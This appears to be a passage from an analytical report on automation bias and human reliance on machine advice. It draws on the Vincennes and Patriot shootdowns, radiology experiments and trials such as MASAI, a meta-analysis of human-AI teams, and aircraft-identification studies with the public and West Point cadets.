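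The altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the team informed over an internal voice circuit, announced that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. He repeated his warnings whenever the circuit was free, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The senior air-warfare officer had the same readout in front of him but did not check it. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" people he knew to be reliable. The captain was dealing with the boats and a jammed gun, and relied on this officer.

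The captain learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had permission to engage at 20 nautical miles but held off, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The reports of a descent started only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Some of the crew's memories may also have formed after the event. One air controller remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles. According to the inquiry, the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Evaluators who rely on interviews after a trial should expect similar errors.

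### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civil?

The inquiry does not support the claim in some recent papers that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civil. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was a job for people. An operator first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders prescribed that label for every track that started in Iran.

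The Mode III code did not establish whether the aircraft was civil or military either. Civil aircraft use this mode, but any other aircraft can use it too, and the inquiry called it the least reliable of the codes for deciding whether to fire. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that Iranian military aircraft were known to send Mode II and Mode III together.

After the Mode II report, another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen that the commanders were watching. Aegis then displayed the crew's own mistake, and anyone who looked up could take it for confirmation. The screen couldn't show live altitude, which might have raised doubts. Aegis recorded data consistent with a civil flight, but the crew had to put these data together themselves. An evaluator who believes that Aegis identified the aircraft correctly may conclude that crews need to trust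 machines more, and overlook that this crew also needed a better display and someone to check the identification.

### Expectation, stress or a slip

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, the investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They attributed the discrepancy to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the Mode II report had convinced the coordinator he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. He had reason to expect one, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Everyone on board also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before.

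The officers on the Vincennes took the altitude from a colleague instead of the console. This was not algorithm aversion, since nobody aboard seems to have distrusted Aegis.

The evidence for scenario fulfilment is indirect. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the report says only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have" played a major role. It also offers a simpler explanation, that the coordinator read out ranges which others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his console. This is quite plausible, because in the last minute before launch the range fell from about 15 nautical miles to 10 while the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to nearly 13,000. Somebody who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have understood thousands of feet. Such a slip under time pressure would reflect a cognitive limit rather than a bias. Three other crew members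 also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Several of its crew saw it climbing, two thought it was a civil flight, and the captain judged it no threat. Tension in the Gulf and similar warnings were therefore not enough to make people see a diving fighter. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying towards it, so comparing the two ships is a poor test of whether stress, expectation or danger explains why their crews judged the aircraft differently.

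Bias may not have decided the outcome. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that the captain would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label or the report of a descent. The aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was closing fast, had not answered any warnings, and could have attacked while climbing. On this view, the rules of engagement and the failed communications explain the shooting. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The investigating officer wrote that a captain who relied on Aegis data alone might not have fired.

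All three belonged to the armed forces whose conduct was in question, and the chairman also put the main blame on Iran. The investigating officer's judgement is the least favourable to the crew, and the tapes support it best, but the tapes cannot show what the captain would have done with correct information.

Communications did little to help identify the aircraft. The Vincennes addressed some of its warnings to an "Iranian F-14" on a military distress frequency. It also called on the international distress frequency, but the airline pilots were busy with take-off and probably not listening. A sailor on the ship looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. An officer suggested aloud that the contact might be a commercial aircraft.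 The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the engagement continued.

### Army and Navy practice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of three case studies of automation bias and how to reduce it. The official reports show that Patriot's software classified the target and operators were trained to act on the result unless something stopped them. On the Vincennes, by contrast, operators assigned the identity, and only the captain or the tactical action officer could authorise weapons.

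The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control for Patriot, but the Vincennes had plenty of both. Human control protects against a wrong label from the machine only if the operators look at independent evidence, and on the Vincennes reports passed up the chain without anyone checking them. The Navy's practice might still have saved the Tornado, because a Patriot crew in the habit of asking what a contact was might have used the minute differently. The same habit might have led to deaths in a heavy missile attack.

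Two wartime shootings by Patriot crews in 2003 and one by the Vincennes in 1988 cannot show which practice is safer overall. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of crew the same mix of friendly aircraft, airliners and real missiles, and count the losses from each type of error.

### Scenarios that would have exposed the failures

The obvious test scenario for Patriot is a friendly aircraft that looks hostile. Its transponder is dead, it descends towards a base near the battery, and the battery has no link to its headquarters. Testers can first run the software without a crew, which would show that its criteria for classifying a target as a missile are too broad. They can then give crews the wrong classification and one minute to respond.

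The trial also needs real missiles, because a crew can avoid shooting down friends by never firing. Suppose 20 crews each face one friendly aircraft and one real missile, both labelled as missiles. If every crew fires at both, they are relying too much on the labels. If new training leads 12 crews to spare the aircraft, but five of these also let the missile through, the Army has to decide whether sparing 12 aircraft justifies missing five missiles. The trial should therefore report both figures. Since planted errors can make crews unusually watchful, testers should spread the wrong labels thinly through long, mostly uneventful sessions.

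A scenario based on the Vincennes would have a late civil flight take off from a shared military airfield during a gunfight. To find out whether expectation caused the error, testers could show a stray Mode II code to half of the crews, then compare the altitudes that people announce with those on their consoles. If only the crews that expect an F-14 report a descent, scenario fulfilment becomes much more credible. If both groups make the mistake equally often, the display or the voice procedure is the more likely cause. The same trial could also test the suggestion by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

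The choice of crew also matters. The Vincennes held three rules-of-engagement exercises in May 1988, and the inquiry considered the crew adequately trained. But the captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and given him extra radio duties. This left an inexperienced officer, who had qualified through on-the-job training, as anti-air warfare coordinator. General Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

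The tapes record that this officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons in the firing sequence while a colleague asked the system for a guidance radar more than 20 times. A trial with a hand-picked crew would not have revealed this, nor would one that recorded only whether the missile hit. Crist suggested that the Navy build measures of human performance into its battle simulations, to see how stress and sudden overload affect the people in them. A simulation cannot make a crew fear for their lives, but it can reproduce a jammed gun, a crowded voice circuit and a colleague shouting the wrong altitude.

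## Radiologists who read images with AI advice

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question the machine's label. A radiologist can usually spend a few minutes on an image and go back to it, so time pressure is less likely to explain a bad decision. In experiments, radiologists have still followed wrong advice and made poor use of good advice. But when a Swedish programme tried AI in real breast screening, its radiologists found more cancers and did much less reading.

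### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

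| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. The supposed AI was right on 70% of the 40 images. Weighting the two columns 70/30 gives a team accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced group, so only the very experienced did as well as the advice alone.

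Some of this reliance was reasonable. A person with no earlier opinion of a system that has just been right ten times in a row could put the chance that its next answer is right at about 92% (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). The radiologists also gave no unassisted ratings for comparison, so some of the 12 images may just have been harder to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the percentages do not carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

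A smaller experiment did include unassisted readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. This is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect experts, because each group had so few readers and wrong advice did affect the very experienced mammogram readers.

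An AI can also mislead by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers' eyes also settled less often and for less time on these images. The lack of a mark may therefore have affected where readers looked, before they judged what they saw. Telling readers to be more sceptical of the AI's findings would do little to prevent this, because in these cases the AI gives them no finding to question.

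One of the remedies Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America was to show radiologists the probability behind each AI suggestion. But they then have to combine that probability with their own judgement, which is also difficult.

### A Bayesian benchmark for using advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 60%, for instance, means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The ideal reader starts with the odds that the image and the patient's history suggest, then multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence:

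Odds after seeing the AI = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives this result for patients with the condition as for patients without it. The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so the ideal reader calculates the ratio only among patients whose X-rays gave the radiologist the same impression. Otherwise, a faint shadow that influenced both the radiologist and the AI would be counted twice.

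To describe real readers, Agarwal and colleagues take logarithms and add two weights:

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before)

This is Bayes' rule when b and d both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct. When b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They call the opposite case, where b is larger than d, automation bias.

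In an invented example, a radiologist puts the probability of a lung abnormality at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The abnormality is present in 10% of all patients, but in 45% of those who receive this pair of estimates from this radiologist and the AI. An ideal reader would therefore revise the 60% to 45%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of (0.45 / 0.55) / (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.55.

A reader who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence compares its 30% with the 10% for all patients. This gives a likelihood ratio of (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 3.86. The table shows each reader's final probability, using Agarwal and colleagues' estimated weights of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

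| Reader | Odds after seeing the AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.82 | 45% |
| Gives the AI too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 1) | 1.5 × 0.55^0.26 = 1.28 | 56% |
| Treats the AI as independent (b = 1, d = 1) | 1.5 × 3.86 = 5.8 | 85% |
| Makes both errors (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 1.5^0.88 × 3.86^0.26 = 2.03 | 67% |

The reader who only underweights the AI moves from 60% in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI advice can never make such a reader's decisions worse. The reader who treats the AI as independent moves in the wrong direction because 30% is high for an average patient, even though it is low for one whose X-ray already looks suspicious.

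The radiologist who makes both errors ends at 67%, further from the right answer than before seeing the advice. But underweighting the advice makes the final error smaller in this case. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining that both judgements rest on the same image, the estimate would rise towards 85%.

### How real radiologists compared

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. They reported a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some of them read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how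 the advice changed a particular judgement.

Many lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard the AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

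When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them but were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's probability helped when it was close to zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the range, where it is least informative.

The model that best fitted these judgements included both errors. To check it, the researchers sorted the judgements by how the advice should affect a reader who treats the AI as independent. In 25% of them, the advice should help such a reader, and the radiologists' average error fell by 9.5 percentage points. In 23%, it should mislead such a reader, and the error rose by 4.2 points. In the other 52%, the theory makes no clear prediction, and the error rose by 3.2 points. These changes almost cancel out, so a tester who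 looked only at the average would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

The five experts may be wrong about some patients, but the results were similar under several other scoring standards. The researchers had not registered the belief-updating analysis in advance, so the exact weights are less certain than the main finding that average accuracy did not improve. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect, in another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations.

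Radiologists who give AI too little weight on average can still be misled by it in a particular case, as the example shows. The underweighting found here is therefore compatible with the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists followed the AI's mistakes. The form of the advice may also matter, because a suggested rating is easy to accept as it stands, while a radiologist given a probability of 30% still has to make the decision.

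### The Swedish screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to this procedure or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers.

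The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the raw counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

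| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%, according to Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*.

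The trial also does not establish that AI reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%, as both Scimex and Telegraph India report. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. This supports the claim that the programme can save almost half of the reading without a large loss of safety.

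The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the woman. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

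Kalyan Sivasailam, who heads an Indian radiology AI company and was not involved in the trial, told Telegraph India that Sweden had a well-organised programme, standardised equipment and experienced radiologists. He thought the result would be hard to repeat in India, where equipment and image quality vary widely.

### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

How much wrong advice lowers radiologists' overall accuracy depends on how often the AI gives it. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right. If 30% of the advice is wrong, their overall accuracy falls by 18 points (0.30 × 60). With an AI that was wrong 3% of the time, it would fall by 1.8 points. They might check a more reliable AI less carefully, so the true loss could be larger, but an experiment with many planted errors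 will still exaggerate the harm in ordinary use.

Experiments also usually include far more disease than ordinary practice does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In the AI-supported group of the Swedish trial, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the interval that followed. When cancer is so much more common, radiologists may report it more readily than they do at work.

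Participants in an experiment also know that their mistakes will not harm any patient. They may take less care than usual, or more because researchers are watching. Agarwal and colleagues partly checked for this by offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Their participants also agreed with the expert standard about as often as did the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. Low stakes are therefore probably not the main reason the AI failed to help in that experiment.

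The division of work probably matters more. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI could help only if a radiologist combined two probabilities well. In the Swedish trial, much of the saving came from using the AI to select images for a second radiologist, which required no such calculation. A radiologist still read every image, so a woman whom the AI wrongly classed as low-risk had one chance of detection instead of two. The trial cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the help with detection, and it does not show how often the radiologists followed wrong advice.

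Another Swedish study, in Stockholm, replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI that read independently. AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist and the AI did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives overall. If the radiologist reads the image before seeing the AI's verdict, the AI cannot influence that reading. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites was testing whether software could replace the second reader.

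Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to assign chest X-rays, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis, and their results also favour keeping the two judgements apart. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability estimate. If they had been ideal Bayesian readers, the policy would have shown them the AI's advice far more often. The calculation considers one medical condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would not behave differently once they knew that the AI had passed them the harder cases.

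The studies also make different comparisons. The Swedish trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It shows that AI can improve a screening programme, but it cannot show whether the combination is better than the AI by itself, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

### Differences between readers

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. This figure alone is weak evidence of individual differences, because about the same share would have improved by chance if the AI had made no difference to anyone. But the researchers also estimated the weights b and d for each radiologist and found that they varied from one radiologist to another.

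Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, who found that neither a radiologist's experience nor their unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues also cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because radiologists must recognise when their own judgement is weak to know when to give the AI's more weight. In the mammogram experiment, experience did protect readers against wrong advice, but using an AI well involves more than resisting its errors.

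Radiologists' records from everyday practice also show large differences between them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI.

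The radiologists also came to reject fewer of the AI's positive findings, from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Rejection rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not show which findings were wrong. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of diagnostic errors. A hospital could learn more by having independent experts review a random sample of the AI's positive findings each year and recording how many of the correct and incorrect ones its radiologists had accepted.

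A trial in the first month would not have shown the drop in rejections. A small trial might also have included mostly readers who accept nearly everything, or mostly readers who reject half, so evaluators should report results for each reader.

### Skill after regular use of AI

Operators who rely on an AI every day may become worse at the task without it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

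*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

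The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively, which would be consistent with the eye movements of the mammogram readers. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so the results do not show how trainees would respond. Three months is too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change of habit.

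A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI regularly and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI at intervals. It could also keep testing the first group after they stop using AI, to see whether their detection rate recovers. The same design would suit radiology. The Swedish trial did not test how well its radiologists read images without AI afterwards, although this matters whenever the software fails or a hospital withdraws it.

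### Other human–AI teams

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues extends beyond radiology. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the team did worse.

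| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. The difference between the last two rows is much clearer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI also 73% and the team 69%. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are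 also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists chose between fixed options, and the AI was better than most of them. Vaccaro and colleagues associate both features with performance losses in human–AI teams, so the radiologists' failure to benefit was typical of such teams rather than specific to radiologists.

The meta-analysis also found that two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those teams did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but the result is too uncertain to show that dividing the work is generally superior.

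These averages describe systems from before mid-2023 and should not be used to predict how current ones perform. The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI also found a shortfall, though on limited evidence. If the earlier pattern holds, better AI could make this shortfall more common, because people will outperform the AI on fewer tasks.

A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, which gave them little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams tended to do better in experiments with this feedback. When participants received feedback, AI explanations were associated with teams outperforming the better of the person and the AI working alone, but without feedback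 they were associated with teams falling short of it. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the reanalysis cannot prove that feedback caused the improvement.

Radiologists in breast screening can learn within weeks whether a woman they recalled had cancer, but a cancer they missed may take two years to appear. They therefore find out about the AI's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it missed, and may learn to distrust its warnings while continuing to trust it when it flags nothing. A training set of old mammograms with known outcomes could give them both kinds of feedback on the same day.

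## Identifying aircraft with AI advice: the public in nine countries and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people's knowledge of AI affected their use of its advice. They asked members of the public to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones, a task few of them had probably done before. A later study repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who followed wrong advice less often. The cadets differed from the public in much more than training, so training may not explain why they showed less automation bias.

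### The task

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, or urban adults in China and Russia. Participants learned to classify an aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then did five untimed practice rounds and found out after each whether they were right.

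Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or fully hidden. After they answered, a supposed team member gave a recommendation. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". Participants could then keep their answer or switch. In about one in nine rounds, they got no advice and their first answer stood.

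The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. This was true regardless of whether the AI was described as extensively tested or unfinished, and the descriptions gave participants no reason to suspect it.

### Who switched, and when

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. If the advice is right at random, it contradicts a person's first answer in about half of all rounds, so participants switched in at most 46% of disagreements.

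Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background on an index from 0 to 1 that combines a short quiz about AI, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and AI applications. In their main result, they estimated that people with no AI background switched in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, people with some background in 25%, and people at the top of the scale in 16%. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

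The fall to 16% is less secure than the rise. If x is a person's AI background, the researchers' equation is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

If the rate is 20% at x = 0, the equation gives 25% at its peak and 16% at x = 1. But nobody in the sample scored 1. The highest score in the published table is 0.86, for which the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is also little direct evidence about people who know a lot. In the unadjusted data, switching peaks near the average score and then declines, which supports the general shape of the curve but not a precise figure for experts.

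In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers on AI advice. These rounds seem to have combined less time with more hidden features, so their effects cannot be separated, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent. Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

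Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching on its advice by only 1.7 points on average. These descriptions mattered more to people who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust paid them little attention. People switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the AI when testing was incomplete.

### When switching makes sense

A switch can correct a mistake or introduce one, so a high switching rate is not in itself a sign of bias. Whether it is sensible to switch depends on how good the adviser is compared with the person. Let a be the person's accuracy and p the adviser's, and suppose they make their mistakes independently. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree:

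- the person is right and the adviser wrong in a share a(1 − p) of all rounds
- the adviser is right and the person wrong in a share p(1 − a)

The second share is larger whenever p is greater than a. A person who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always switch if the adviser is more accurate than they are, and never switch otherwise.

With no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. If someone with that accuracy believes that a tested AI is right 70% of the time, they should expect it to be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, so it makes sense to switch to its answer. Someone who is right 77% of the time and has the same belief about the AI should keep their own answer.

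Because the advice was random, following it could not help anyone who did better than chance. Each switch lowered the average participant's chance of being right only slightly, from 53% to 47%. For someone with an accuracy of 77%, a switch lowered it to 23%.

Horowitz and Kahn also report a measure closer to calibrated reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, they calculated what share of the switches that followed the advice corrected an error. The share rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing when to switch, a benefit that the overall switching rate does not measure.

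### The repetition at West Point

In 2026, researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy published a repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports that the researchers compared the cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public from the original nine-country sample, who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

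| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched, in the summary tables | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Switched, in the comparison of advisers | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| The same, adviser extensively tested | 0.117 | 0.085 |
| The same, adviser still in testing | 0.114 | 0.046 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
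| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of switching rates probably describe the same behaviour with different denominators. For the public, the lower set gives rates of 0.121 for AI advice and 0.111 for human advice. These add up to 0.232, the overall rate in the summary tables, whereas their average is 0.116. One would expect this if the researchers divided the switches on AI advice by all rounds with advice, including those with a human adviser.

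If so, the lower figures need doubling. The cadets would have switched about 17% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 9% when it was not, while the public switched about 23% of the time either way. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, and the cadets' figures add up to about 0.13 instead of 0.14, so this explanation is likely but not certain. By either measure, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

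The percentages for wrong and right advice have a similar problem. The researchers say they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, totalling 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets. But these totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. Each person had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes about 1,560 rounds for the public and 524 for the cadets.

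About half of that advice was wrong, so the public followed roughly 18% of the wrong recommendations and the cadets 8%. A statistical model in the cadet study gives almost the same rates, 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjusting for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice therefore does not depend on how the researchers counted the rounds.

The rejection rates are much less reliable. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The cadets received about 258 correct recommendations in these rounds and were counted as rejecting 229. If they were right on their own 77% of the time, as they were in practice, only about 59 of the 258 would have contradicted them, so in most of the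 229 cases the cadet probably agreed with the AI. The similar rates of 45.1% and 44.4% cannot show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, or that either group rejected good advice more readily than it followed bad advice.

Cadets' attitudes to AI did not predict their behaviour well. They scored slightly higher than the public on a trust index (0.61 against 0.59) but switched less often. They were more likely to see benefits in AI, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust and reliance as distinct, with a non-linear relationship between them. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace counting how often operators follow bad advice.

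### Did training make the difference?

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that determining the cause is beyond the scope of their study. They did not compare cadets who had taken a particular course with cadets who had not.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. People who are right 77% of the time have good reason to ignore an adviser that would help someone who is guessing. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. Someone who guesses will get at least four right 19% of the time, and someone whose true accuracy is 77% will get three or fewer right about a third of the time. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes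 only part of any real difference in skill.

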